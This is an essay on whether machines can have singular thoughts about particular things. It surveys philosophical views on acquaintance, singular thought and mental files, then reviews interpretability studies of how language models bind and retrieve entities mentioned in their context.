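If stored structure can't settle who "Peano" refers to, something outside that structure must help determine it. For a word in a public language, the causal chain of uses is a good candidate, but it is less clear that such a chain is enough for thinking about Peano, as opposed to using a word that refers to him. Bertrand Russell held that thinking about a particular thing requires acquaintance with it. Later philosophers have loosened this requirement, split it in two or dropped it, and what a machine would need in order to think about a particular thing depends heavily on who is right.

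### Russell's distinction

Russell's *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* begins with a voter who knows that the candidate with the most votes will win, but not who that candidate is. The voter knows the winner only by description, as "the candidate with the most votes". Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, and it involves no inference or knowledge of truths. In a passage that McGinn quotes in *Knowledge of Things*, Russell adds that acquaintance with a thing is logically independent of knowing truths about it, although people may never have one without the other. So storing more true sentences about Peano would never amount to acquaintance with him.

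Russell changed his mind about what people are acquainted with. *Reclaiming Russellian Singular Thoughts*, by Geirsson, discusses notes from 1903 in which Russell is acquainted with a man named Smith and learns that Smith is married. Russell can then think about Smith's wife, but only as whoever is married to Smith. By 1912 he no longer thought he was acquainted even with Smith. He was acquainted only with sense-data, such as the colours and shapes that make up Smith's appearance, and knew Smith by description as the physical object that caused them. As Crane (2011) points out in *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, Russell also counted the self and universals such as similarity among the objects of acquaintance, so he can't have meant only perception through the senses.

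The later view separates what people say from what they think. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, explains this with Russell's example of someone who says "Bismarck was an astute diplomatist". The speaker's assertion is about Bismarck himself. But the speaker is not acquainted with Bismarck, so the speaker's thought is descriptive, perhaps that the first chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomatist.

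As the philosopher Robin Jeshion sums up the usual modern standard, a person can be acquainted with an object through perception, memory or a chain of communication. A historian can therefore be acquainted with Aristotle, because his name has come down from people who saw him. Hardly anyone now limits acquaintance to sense-data and the like.

Pepp, in *Principles of Acquaintance*, describes the third route as being referred to an object, which happens when a hearer understands someone's use of a word for it. Acquaintance by this route therefore takes more than picking up a name. A language model that has read about Peano is at the end of a chain of communication, but whether it is acquainted with him, even in this generous sense, depends on whether it understands what it has read.

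### Two principles of acquaintance

Russell wrote that "all thinking has to start from acquaintance". Pepp argues that this can mean two things. According to the content principle, an object can be part of what someone thinks only if that person is acquainted with it. According to the basic principle, a person must be acquainted with an object to think about it, unless the thought is about the object because the object fits a condition. The basic principle is about how a thought comes to be about its object, whatever the thought's content.

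Suppose Jane thinks that the biggest of all tigers must be scary. The biggest tiger is Greta, whom Jane has never come across, so Greta comes into the thought only by fitting the condition. Jane then decides to call the biggest tiger "Biggie" and thinks "Biggie is scary". Some philosophers hold that she now has a singular thought about Greta. Most find this too easy, especially since Jane would also seem to have learned something new, that Biggie is the biggest tiger, just by making up a name. (Evans had a similar name, "Julius", for whoever invented the zip. Chrisley, in *Singular Terms and Reference*, places such names somewhere between descriptions and ordinary proper names.)

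The content principle explains what went wrong, because making up a name did not acquaint Jane with Greta. But the philosophers John Hawthorne and David Manley imagine that Jane has a magic arm that reaches out and touches whichever tiger is biggest. While touching the animal, she names it "Biggie". This time she does perceive Greta, yet it seems just as odd to say that she has made a discovery. A lack of acquaintance can't have been the problem in the first case if acquaintance doesn't help in this one. Hawthorne and Manley suggest that the notion of acquaintance is "a dispensable relic of a bygone era".

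The content principle also has direct counterexamples. A mechanic sees the state of a car and thinks "that engine is destroyed" without having seen the engine, yet his thought seems to be about that particular engine. Pepp replies that such cases don't undermine the basic principle, because the mechanic's thought picks out the engine through a condition, "the engine of this car". Similarly, Jane's thoughts about Biggie depend on the condition "the biggest tiger", however long she uses the name.

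The basic principle is more useful for deciding whether an AI system refers directly. It doesn't require a theory of what thoughts are made of, and we can test whether a thought reaches its object through a condition by supposing that the object doesn't meet that condition.

An example from the philosopher David Kaplan shows that this test can mislead. Kaplan's computer disappears from his desk, and he looks for "the person who stole my computer". He finds the man who took it, but the man had a right to the computer, so there was no theft. Kaplan seems to have been thinking about him all along, although the man didn't fit the description and Kaplan had never perceived him.

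Pepp offers two possible explanations. Kaplan may have had another description to rely on, such as "whoever took the thing that used to be on my desk". Or the empty desk may have been a record through which he indirectly perceived the man, much as security footage might have been. The first explanation matters for tests that give a language model a false description, since the model may be relying on another description that is true. The second would make acquaintance much easier for machines, since a system that processes purchases could then be indirectly perceiving the people who made them.

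### Evans on knowing which thing one is thinking about

Evans denied that a description settles which twin a person loves, but in his later book, *The Varieties of Reference*, he held that a causal connection is not enough for thought either. He required that people know which thing they are thinking about, in the sense of being able to distinguish it from all other things, and he called this requirement Russell's Principle. *Understanding Evans* (Grush, 2018) lists three of the ways to meet it: perceiving the thing now, being able to recognise it, or knowing facts that single it out.

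Evans argued against what he called the Photograph Model, which holds that a thought is about whatever produced the information in it, just as a photograph is of whoever was in front of the camera. He agreed that thoughts based on information from an object need a causal link to it. But the link might be too complicated for the thinker to use it to find the object.

The philosopher John Campbell objected with a case in which someone sees a tomato in an angled mirror, and it appears to be where a second, identical tomato is. The viewer is surely thinking about the reflected tomato, but Campbell took Evans to imply that they can't be, because they are wrong about where it is. Grush answers that Evans requires only an ability to discover the right location. A viewer who can walk around and notice the mirror may have that ability.

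Evans holds that people who know only that Feynman was some physicist don't refute Russell's Principle. When they use his name, it refers to him because of its history, but they can't think about him. Sainsbury considers this position untenable. Suppose a lecturer tells a class that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher, and the students then write essays. Evans would have to say that some students might merely refer to Hume while others also think about him, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell the two groups apart.

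Sainsbury also uses one of Evans's own examples against him. A man once saw two indistinguishable steel balls and now remembers only one of them. On the common-sense view, he is thinking about the ball he remembers. Evans disagreed because the man knows nothing that distinguishes it from the other. The ball does differ from the other in being the source of his memory, but Evans required the man to appreciate this himself. Sainsbury sees no justification for this extra demand.

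The criticism is persuasive for people. A student who uses the name "Hume" intends to refer to Hume, and as Sainsbury says, intending something with respect to a person is a way of thinking about that person. But this argument does not apply to a system without intentions. If Koch is right that a model's names refer even though the model intends nothing, its word "Hume" could refer to Hume without any thought about him, which Sainsbury denies can happen with students.

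Gersel, in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, argues that Evans never meant Russell's Principle to fix reference. On this reading, the source of a thinker's information could determine which thing a thought is about, while the ability to tell that thing apart from others determines whether the thinker can have the thought. Stored facts might then give a model the ability it needs to think about Peano, even if they don't make its word "Peano" refer to him.

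### Geirsson on attention

Geirsson also thinks that a causal chain is enough for a name to refer, but that a singular thought about an ordinary object requires having perceived it and paid conscious attention to it. Suppose a friend mentions a new neighbour, Travis, who has just retired. The hearer can now use "Travis" to refer to the neighbour but, in Geirsson's view, can think of him only under descriptions such as "my friend's newly retired neighbour". The hearer has a general understanding of the name (knowing how to use it) but lacks the specific understanding that comes from knowing that it belongs to this very person.

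Perceiving something isn't enough either. A person scanning a crowd sees many faces but has no singular thought about any of them until one catches their attention. Geirsson thinks seeing traces of a thing is also not enough. Jeshion holds that a hiker who finds fresh bear droppings can think "he is close to us" about that particular bear. Geirsson replies that we have the same kind of causal connection to whoever assembled our hamburger, and it doesn't give us singular thoughts about that person. But photographs and television may be enough, because they show what a thing looks like.

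Geirsson's argument is weak where it infers that the hearer's thought about Travis is descriptive from the fact that the hearer can express it only by giving a description. Someone can have a description to offer without thinking by means of it. If the friend was wrong and Travis hasn't retired, the hearer still has a false belief about Travis, so the thought doesn't seem to depend on his fitting "newly retired neighbour". A description such as "the man my friend mentioned" would still fit Travis, but it raises the same difficulty as causal descriptivism, since a child could pick up the name without ever thinking in those terms.

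The condition about attention is harder to apply to a machine. If "conscious" means that there must be something it is like to attend, a behavioural test could not easily show that a machine meets the condition. But Geirsson borrows an account on which the contents of conscious attention must be available for thought and report. Researchers could test a vision-language model for this availability, for example by asking it questions about one face among many. A model that passed would meet a necessary condition of such attention on this account, but the test would not establish whether the model is conscious.

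### Singular thought without acquaintance

Other philosophers drop acquaintance altogether. Crane defines a singular thought by its role in the thinker's mind. Someone who sees a man slipping away from the table and thinks "that man stole my wallet" has a singular thought because they are trying to refer to one particular person. The thought would be singular even if the attempt failed.

In 1859, Le Verrier introduced the name "Vulcan" for a supposed planet between Mercury and the Sun that turned out not to exist. Yet the thought "Vulcan might appear tonight" worked in astronomers' minds much as "Neptune might appear tonight" did. Crane concludes that both thoughts were singular, although only the second had a referent. Nobody can be acquainted with a planet that doesn't exist, so singular thought can't require acquaintance.

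But making up a name isn't enough to have a singular thought. Kaplan suggested calling the first person born in the next century "Newman 1", and Crane thinks that a person who uses this name has nobody in particular in mind. Jeshion gives the example of a man, adopted as a child, who says of his biological mother "I'd do anything to meet her". He has never met her and nobody has told him about her, but his thoughts are directed at one person. Jeshion explains the difference by saying that people open a mental file on something only if it matters to their plans, feelings or motivations, and that they think singular thoughts by means of such files.

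In Pepp's continuation of the story, the man hires a detective, who comes back, says "I found her. She is your mother, all right" and drops dead, leaving no records. The man can do nothing with this news, but Pepp thinks something important has changed. Before, he could think about his mother only as whoever gave birth to him, but now someone who has met her has told him about her.

Crane and Pepp can both be right about this man. His thought may have had the role of a singular thought from the beginning, while a direct relation to his mother began only with the detective's report. The same could be true of a machine. An AI agent looking for the cause of a software fault might open a record called "the culprit", add clues to it and plan around it before having any contact with the faulty component. The record would have much of the role that Crane describes, but what it referred to would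 still depend on the description "whatever is causing this fault".

### Mental files

A mental file is a store of information about one object. Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, holds that a file refers to the object its information comes from, even if the information is wrong. The information comes through "epistemically rewarding" relations, which let a person learn about the object, such as seeing a man or hearing about him through a chain of communication. People don't have to think about the relation to benefit from it. For example, someone who sees a shape in the fog can wonder what it is without thinking of it as "what I am now seeing". Psychologists have also proposed that the visual system keeps track of objects without describing them.

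Files also explain how people combine information. Suppose a student has learned that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read, but not that they were the same man. The student has two files and can't conclude that some bald man was well-read. After learning that Cicero is Tully, the student links the files, and information can pass between them.

Within one mental file, a thinker can combine information without a separate identity premise. Someone who believes that Cicero was bald and that Cicero was well-read can conclude at once that someone was both bald and well-read. This inference doesn't rely on an unstated premise, "Cicero is Cicero". If it did, the thinker would need another premise to establish that the name in this premise stands for the same man as the name in the other two, and so on without end. At some point a thinker simply has to treat two pieces of information as being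 about one thing. Researchers can investigate whether a machine does this by studying how it processes information, without asking what it believes.

Recanati distinguishes three kinds of file:

- A proto-file accepts information from only one relation, such as what a person can see of a man while watching him.
- A conceptual file still depends on one relation but also accepts information from elsewhere. Someone watching a man mow his lawn may recognise him as Noam Chomsky and add what they have read about Chomsky. The file disappears when they stop watching, and its contents pass to other files.
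- An encyclopedia entry lasts, and it accepts information about its object from any source.

A language model's information about a user's cousin Petra, picked up during a conversation, is a little like a temporary file, while its information about Peano, learned in training, is more like an encyclopedia entry. The comparison is loose, because the network need not have a separate store built in for each person. Files in human heads are a metaphor too. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, agree with the philosopher Aidan Gray that saying a file is "labelled" with a name doesn't explain what connects the file to the name.

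Two of Recanati's students, Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner, objected that the theory is circular. If a file collects whatever the thinker takes to be about the same object, the thinker must already be able to think about that object. Recanati replies that, in proto-files at least, the cognitive system groups the information automatically, without any judgement by the person. This reply is good as far as it goes, and it helps with machines, because a network could group information in the same way. But people use judgement when they decide that something they have heard belongs in an existing file, so the objection has more force against conceptual files.

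It is also unclear how rewarding the relation must be. Pepp (2019), in *The Problem of First-Person Aboutness*, contrasts views that require a way of gaining knowledge with views on which the object only has to make some cognitive impact on the thinker. The weaker requirement would suit philosophers who think that a network carries information but knows nothing. (Thoughts about oneself are difficult for both kinds of view, since they seem to be about the thinker even when the thinker perceives and remembers nothing.)

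### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever apply the theory of mental files to an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage and gives the bank details of her finances and access to her social media accounts. The bank turns this information into a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. SmartCredit processes the list and outputs 550, a very poor credit score, and the bank rejects her application.

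SmartCredit calculates risk from a large collection of features, which Cappelen and Dever call C, and the name "Lucie" need not play any significant part in the calculation. We would naturally say that SmartCredit has rated Lucie as high risk, but perhaps the output really means "something satisfying C is high risk", and the bank merely assumes that Lucie satisfies C. That would be a descriptivist account of SmartCredit.

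Suppose that C has only ten entries. Seven come from Lucie's application and accounts, but three of those are no longer true of her. The remaining three come from a stranger, Nora, whose records a credit bureau has mixed up with Lucie's. They are true of Nora and false of Lucie. By coincidence, five of the seven entries from Lucie are also true of Nora.

| | Entries true of her | Entries that came from her |
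|---|---|---|
| Lucie | 4 | 7 |
| Nora | 8 | 3 |

If the output is about whoever satisfies all ten entries, it is about nobody. If it is about whoever satisfies most of them, it is about Nora. In that case 550 might be a fair score for Nora, and Lucie would be confused to complain that SmartCredit had scored her wrongly. But her complaint seems reasonable. The bank's rating of Lucie relies on false information about her, just as people who credit Einstein with the atomic bomb have a false belief about Einstein.

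Cappelen and Dever can explain this by treating C as a mental file that refers to the dominant source of its information, as Evans thought names do. Lucie supplied seven of the ten entries, so the score is about her.

Their statement of the principle needs a small change. It says that a system can refer to the dominant source of information "given as input in the training stage". But SmartCredit was trained on millions of old credit cases, and it receives Lucie's details only when she applies. To connect the score to Lucie, the principle has to cover information that a system receives in use.

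A harder problem is what makes a source dominant. Evans didn't think it was just a matter of counting how much information each source supplied. Suppose Nora's three entries are a bankruptcy and two unpaid loans, and SmartCredit would have given a good score without them. Lucie supplied more of the information, but Nora's entries brought the score down to 550. If the dominant source is the one with the most influence on the output, the score is about Nora again.

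Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge. On a simple count, the bank gains more knowledge by taking the file to be about Lucie, by four entries to three. The file contains eight truths about Nora and only four about Lucie, but a belief that is true by coincidence isn't knowledge. Only three of the truths about Nora came from Nora, while all four about Lucie came from Lucie. One more outdated entry would remove this margin, although nobody would then conclude that the score was half about Nora.

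The bank's purposes seem to matter more than the count. It ran SmartCredit to assess the applicant, and the application form connects the list of numbers to her. Cappelen and Dever accept that dominance depends partly on what users care about. In another of their examples, a system receives economic data about the whole United States but gradually comes to rely mostly on the data from California. When it reports that the economy is doing well, it may be unclear which economy it means, and this could depend on whether its users want precise knowledge about California or more general knowledge about the country.

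A file can also change its referent over time. The University of Washington's lecture notes *Evans* retell Evans's example of a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first they are mistaken. But if they die without passing on much about the youth, the hermit becomes the main source of what people associate with the name, and "Turnip" comes to refer to him. If they have passed on plenty of stories about the youth, the name may still refer to the youth. Similarly, if the bank kept adding Nora's records to Lucie's file for years, the file might eventually be about Nora.

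SmartCredit's output can therefore refer to Lucie directly, in the sense that she doesn't have to fit the description in the file, even though its calculation uses only that description. This doesn't show that SmartCredit thinks about her. It can't recognise Lucie, for example, and it doesn't consciously attend to her.

### Conditions for a machine

The views differ over what a machine would need:

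- On Russell's view of 1912, it would have to be directly aware of the thing, and people and ordinary objects would not qualify.
- On Pepp's basic principle, a thought that reaches a concrete object without the object's fitting a condition would have to come from perceiving it, remembering it or understanding what others say about it.
- For Evans in *The Varieties of Reference*, the machine would have to be able to distinguish the thing from everything else. If its thought used information from the thing, it would also need a causal link to it.
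- For Geirsson, a causal chain would be enough for its names to refer, but for a singular thought it would have to perceive the thing, perhaps in a photograph, and pay conscious attention to it.
- For Recanati, it would have to keep information together as being about one thing, in a file that refers to whatever supplies the information through a suitable relation.
- For Cappelen and Dever, the thing would have to be the dominant source of the information behind the output, which depends partly on what the machine's users want to know.
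- For Crane, it would need a state with the role of aiming at one particular thing, whether or not that thing exists. Jeshion would add that the thing must matter to the machine's plans or motivations.

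## How language models pick out things mentioned in their context

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My cousin Petra is a dentist and my neighbour Omar is a baker," and then asks which of them could fix a chipped tooth. The model learned nothing about either person in training, so it has to find the right name in the message. It might look for the name that goes with "dentist", or for the first person mentioned. It might also use a pointer, an internal signal that leads back to the name without including what the message said about the person.

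Recanati suggested that a cognitive system can group information about one object automatically, without any judgement that it belongs together. Since 2023, researchers have studied how language models do something similar with the people and things in a text. They call it binding, which means representing which items belong together, such as Petra with dentistry and Omar with baking. (Vision-language models face the same problem with objects in an image.)

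### Binding vectors

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model must represent that Thailand goes with Bob. The researchers made up this pairing for the test, so training can't have stored it in the network's weights, and the model must represent it in the activations it computes while reading.

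Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a mark to each item, with matching marks for items that belong together. If *e* is a name, *a* is a country and *k* is the number of the pair, then:

- activation for the name = *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)
- activation for the country = *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

The binding vectors *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) depend on which pair an item belongs to, but not on the particular name or country. The model identifies where Bob lives by finding the country whose binding vector matches his.

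The researchers tested this by swapping the marks. They estimated the difference between the two countries' marks by comparing activations across 500 samples, which averaged out the effects of particular countries. They then added this difference to France's activation and subtracted it from Thailand's. If the proposal is right, France now has Bob's mark and Thailand has Alice's, so the model should place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok.

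As predicted, swapping the countries' marks cut the model's accuracy, judged by the original text, from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the names' marks had the same effect, and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

Marks estimated from one task also worked on another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, marks estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the question about cities, compared with 88% for marks estimated from the city texts themselves. Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found that models solved one question-answering task in another way.

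### Looking back with a pointer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined how a model uses such marks to find an answer. In one story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers asked the model what Carla believes her container holds. They proposed that the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which encodes whether it came first or second among things of its kind.

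In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies the same information to two tokens. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside the payload, which is information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later token. Attention compares a query vector computed at the later token with a key vector computed at each earlier token. The query depends on the pointer and the key at the payload's token depends on the address, so the two match and attention copies the payload to the later token.

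The model produces the answer in two lookbacks. It first uses the ordering IDs of Carla and her container to retrieve the ordering ID of the second drink, then uses that ID as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee". This makes sense for a system that processes a story before the question, because it can store addresses alongside information that might be useful later.

The researchers tested the proposal with interchange interventions. They ran the model on two texts and copied the activation at the last token before the answer from one run into the same place in the other. The second text introduced the characters in the opposite order and used new drinks, so its right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned.

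Copying the activation after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the activation already contained the answer by that layer. But copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was not the right answer in either run. The copied activation must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

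Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found similar pointers in a task where things move. For example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock. Next comes an instruction to swap their contents, then a question about what is in R. They found that Gemma and Llama models leave their original records of the boxes largely unchanged when they read about the swap, and redirect their search when the question comes. The models retrieve the word "sock" from the sentence that placed the sock in Box S.

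In Gemma 2 9B, one group of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, did much of the redirecting. When researchers copied these heads' attention pattern from a text whose answer was in a different place, the model's score for "rabbit", the object at that place in the original text, rose by 6.79. In a control, they copied the pattern from a text with a new object, an egg, in the same place as the sock. The score for "egg" rose by only 0.26, so the heads' attention determined which place in the text the model took its answer from but transferred almost nothing about the object in the other text.

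### Position, word and pointer

With only two or three pairs, order of mention is enough to find the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and concluded that models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses the place of the group that the question asks about, such as the fourth.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Tim", and finds the item bound to it.
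- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

In an ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. The researchers separated them with an interchange intervention on two texts:

| | Text being answered | Text supplying the activation |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second group | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third group | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
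| Fourth group | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

Just before the model retrieves its answer to the question about Tim, the researchers replace the activation at its last token with the one from the question about Ann. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains:

- If it contains the place of Ann's group, the model answers "jam", because Ann was in the second group and jam is in the second group of the text being answered.
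- If it contains "Ann", the model answers "ale", which Ann loves in the text being answered.
- If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie", even though pie is now in the third group and Pete is the one who loves it.

If the copied activation had no effect on retrieval, the model would still answer "tea".

Language models need the reflexive mechanism because their attention can draw only on earlier tokens. When a model reaches "tea" in "Tim loves tea", it can add information about "Tim" to the activation for "tea". To answer "What does Tim love?", it can then search for the token with that information. But if the question is "Who loves tea?", searching for a token with information about "tea" won't lead to "Tim", because the model computed its activation for "Tim" before it processed "tea" and can't change it afterwards. The model first has to use "tea" to retrieve a pointer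 to "Tim", and then follow the pointer.

This explanation predicts that models will rely on the reflexive mechanism mainly when the answer comes early in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed this with groups of three items. Models relied on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle.

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism was strong for the first and last groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated position, so the model's positional information seemed to be only approximate.

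Models also differ in how many pairs they can keep apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a text could contain before a model's recall fell halfway from its one-pair level to chance. Across 29 open models, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. Size alone did not explain the range. Pythia with 12 billion parameters reached 4, while the newer Qwen2.5 with 3 billion reached 24.

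### Predicting the mixture

To find out whether three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of their interventions. Suppose a copied activation indicates group *p* by position, group *l* by word and group *r* by pointer. The formula gives the item in group *i* this score:

score(*i*) = *w*<sub>pos</sub> × *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub> (if *i* = *l*) + *w*<sub>ref</sub> (if *i* = *r*)

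*N* is a bell curve centred on group *p*. Its width, σ, is greater when *p* is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms is a bonus for a single group, and its size depends on that group's position in the list.

In the example, *p* = 2, *l* = 1 and *r* = 3. Jam gets the peak of the curve. Ale gets the lexical bonus and pie gets the reflexive bonus. Both also get a little from the curve because they are next to jam. Tea gets only the curve's lower value two places from the peak. The formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

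The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for checking and testing. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of probabilities are identical. The paper reports this as 95% agreement. The score measures how well the formula predicts the model's answers after an intervention, not how often the model is right.

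A prediction based only on exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. The researchers also removed one mechanism at a time:

| Place of the answer in its group | All three | Without positional | Without lexical | Without reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Last | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

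The mixture also changes with the length of the text. As the researchers added more filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

### A pointer or the answer itself

The main experiment leaves another possible explanation for the answer "pie". That was the right answer in the text that supplied the activation, so the copied activation might have contained the answer itself, already retrieved, rather than a pointer to it.

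The researchers tested this by changing the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't appear in the text the model is asked about. If the copied activation contains the answer, the model should output "cod". If it contains only a pointer, there is nothing in the text for the pointer to refer to. They ran this control on questions whose answer comes first in its group, where the reflexive mechanism matters most.

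When researchers copied the activation just before retrieval, the model did not give the word that was missing from its text. When they copied the activation one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give that word, so it does not simply avoid words missing from its text. The earlier activation therefore seems to have contained a pointer that the model could not follow.

### Description, index and label

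The lexical mechanism works rather like a description, because it finds whatever fits "the thing Ann loves", which is pie in one text and ale in the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not themselves connect their mechanisms to philosophical theories of reference.

The reflexive pointer behaves more like one of Kripke's rigid designators. It leads to "pie" in both texts, even the one where Ann loves ale. Pepp tested for direct thought by supposing that the object no longer meets the condition, and the intervention does something similar. The model used "the thing Ann loves" to obtain the pointer, but the pointer still leads to "pie" when pie no longer fits that description.

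But the pointer does carry some information about its target. Since "pie" is in a different group in each text, the pointer can't be finding it by position. It must be sensitive to something about the word itself, so it works more like looking up a label than pointing to a place in the text. A text about two people named Ann would test whether the pointer is sensitive only to the word. If so, it couldn't tell them apart, but if it also included a binding vector, it might. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct items in each text, so their results don't settle this.

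Retrieval by place is harder to classify. "The second thing mentioned" is a description, but the model may not be using it as one. Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's information about the names' positions, even swapping them, and the model still paired each person with the right country. So the order of mention might determine which mark an item gets, even if the model doesn't later use that order to find the item. The mark would then work like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which retrieves whichever coat is on that hook without describing the coat or belonging permanently to it.

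Some models seem to use a two-number index. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts like this one: Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation for each city encoded its person and relation, each numbered in the order the text introduced them. Austin was person 2, relation 1, and Berlin was person 2, relation 2.

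The researchers then gave an example of the relation they wanted, such as "Sean to Phoenix", and asked for the matching city for Jose. When they changed the relation number in the activation for "Phoenix" from 1 to 2, Austin's score fell and Berlin's rose.

Dai and colleagues compare these numbers with the discourse referents of Discourse Representation Theory, a linguistic theory in which "a table" introduces an item *x* and later sentences add information about *x*. The comparison supports treating the index as direct in one respect, since *x* is not a description of the table. But *x* belongs to a representation of the text, and "a table" can introduce it even in fiction, when no such table exists.

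### Where the pointer leads

The pointers in these experiments lead only to a token in the text, or more exactly to the activation at that token. Similarly, the index of a biography of Peano leads a reader to a page, not to Peano himself. A model follows a pointer to "Ann" in the same way whether the text is about a real person or an invented one.

A model can retrieve a name by description without referring to the person by description. Suppose a user calls their cousin Petra a dentist, but she is actually a dental hygienist. If the model searches for the name bound to "dentist", it still finds "Petra", because the description only has to match the text. The model's word "Petra" can then refer to the cousin through the causal chain that runs through the user's message, even though she doesn't fit the description.

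Conversely, a model could use a reflexive pointer to find "Petra" when the user has made her up and the name refers to nobody.

Retrieval can still matter to reference by connecting the model's use of a name to a particular earlier use. A user might mention a sister and a colleague, both called Sam, and then ask what to buy Sam for her retirement. The history of the string "Sam" doesn't determine which of them the model's answer is about. If binding leads the model to the sentence about the colleague, we have a reason to trace its next use of "Sam" back to her. On the inheritance view, binding could supply the last link in the chain of uses.

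### Information the model has but does not use

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B represents lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Using probes, they could read both people's traits from the activations at Bob's tokens. One set of directions, the current-entity slot, encoded Bob's trait, and a largely unrelated set, the prior-entity slot, encoded Alice's.

The researchers then copied activations at Alice's own tokens from a text with a different trait, and the model changed its answer about whether anyone was tall. Doing the same at Bob's tokens instead had almost no effect, although a probe could have read "tall" there. The model did use the prior-entity slot for other questions, such as who came after Alice. So the same activation can help a model place Alice in a sequence without helping it identify her as the tall one.

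The sentence "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is harder for models because it encourages them to bind both people to the single word "food". Bogdan and Lindsey added a second sentence that reversed the roles for drinks, then tested whether models could tell who did what. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, and several larger models often failed. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models tested, mostly succeeded. Most of the interventions described here used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest models may bind items in ways these experiments have not found.

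### One slot for belief and reality

A text can say that a thing has one property and that someone believes it has another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models they studied could answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked for the fact. A model might do this by storing beliefs and facts in different forms, or by storing both colours in the same form and choosing between them when asked.

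The researchers trained a procedure to find the directions in a model's activations that best control its answer when copied from one run to another. They call the directions that control the colour a value slot. The slot they found with questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its original effect in the three main models, so it doesn't separate beliefs from facts.

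At the end of the question, they found other directions, which they call routers, that do separate them. To test a router, they took the component along its direction from an activation on another text, in which someone had a belief about a different object of a different colour. They put this component into the model's activation on a question about the cup that it would normally answer with "red". In every case the model switched to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, rather than the colour from the other text. The router had selected Anna's belief without carrying over a colour, and a separate router selected reality.

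The models also seem to use the routers in normal operation. Removing the belief router's directions from OLMo-2 7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero. In one Qwen model, a probe could identify perfectly from the activation at a colour word whether the colour came from the belief or the reality clause. That information is present there, as Alice's trait is present at Bob's tokens in Qwen3-32B, but the model doesn't use the value slot to choose between belief and reality.

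Another experiment suggests caution about treating a shared slot as a mental file on the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, they found directions that completely controlled which colour the model reported but had no effect on who it said should get the object. Other directions controlled who got the object and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model. If a thinker had a single mental file on the cup, we would expect a change to the cup's colour in that file to affect both what the thinker reports and what the thinker infers.

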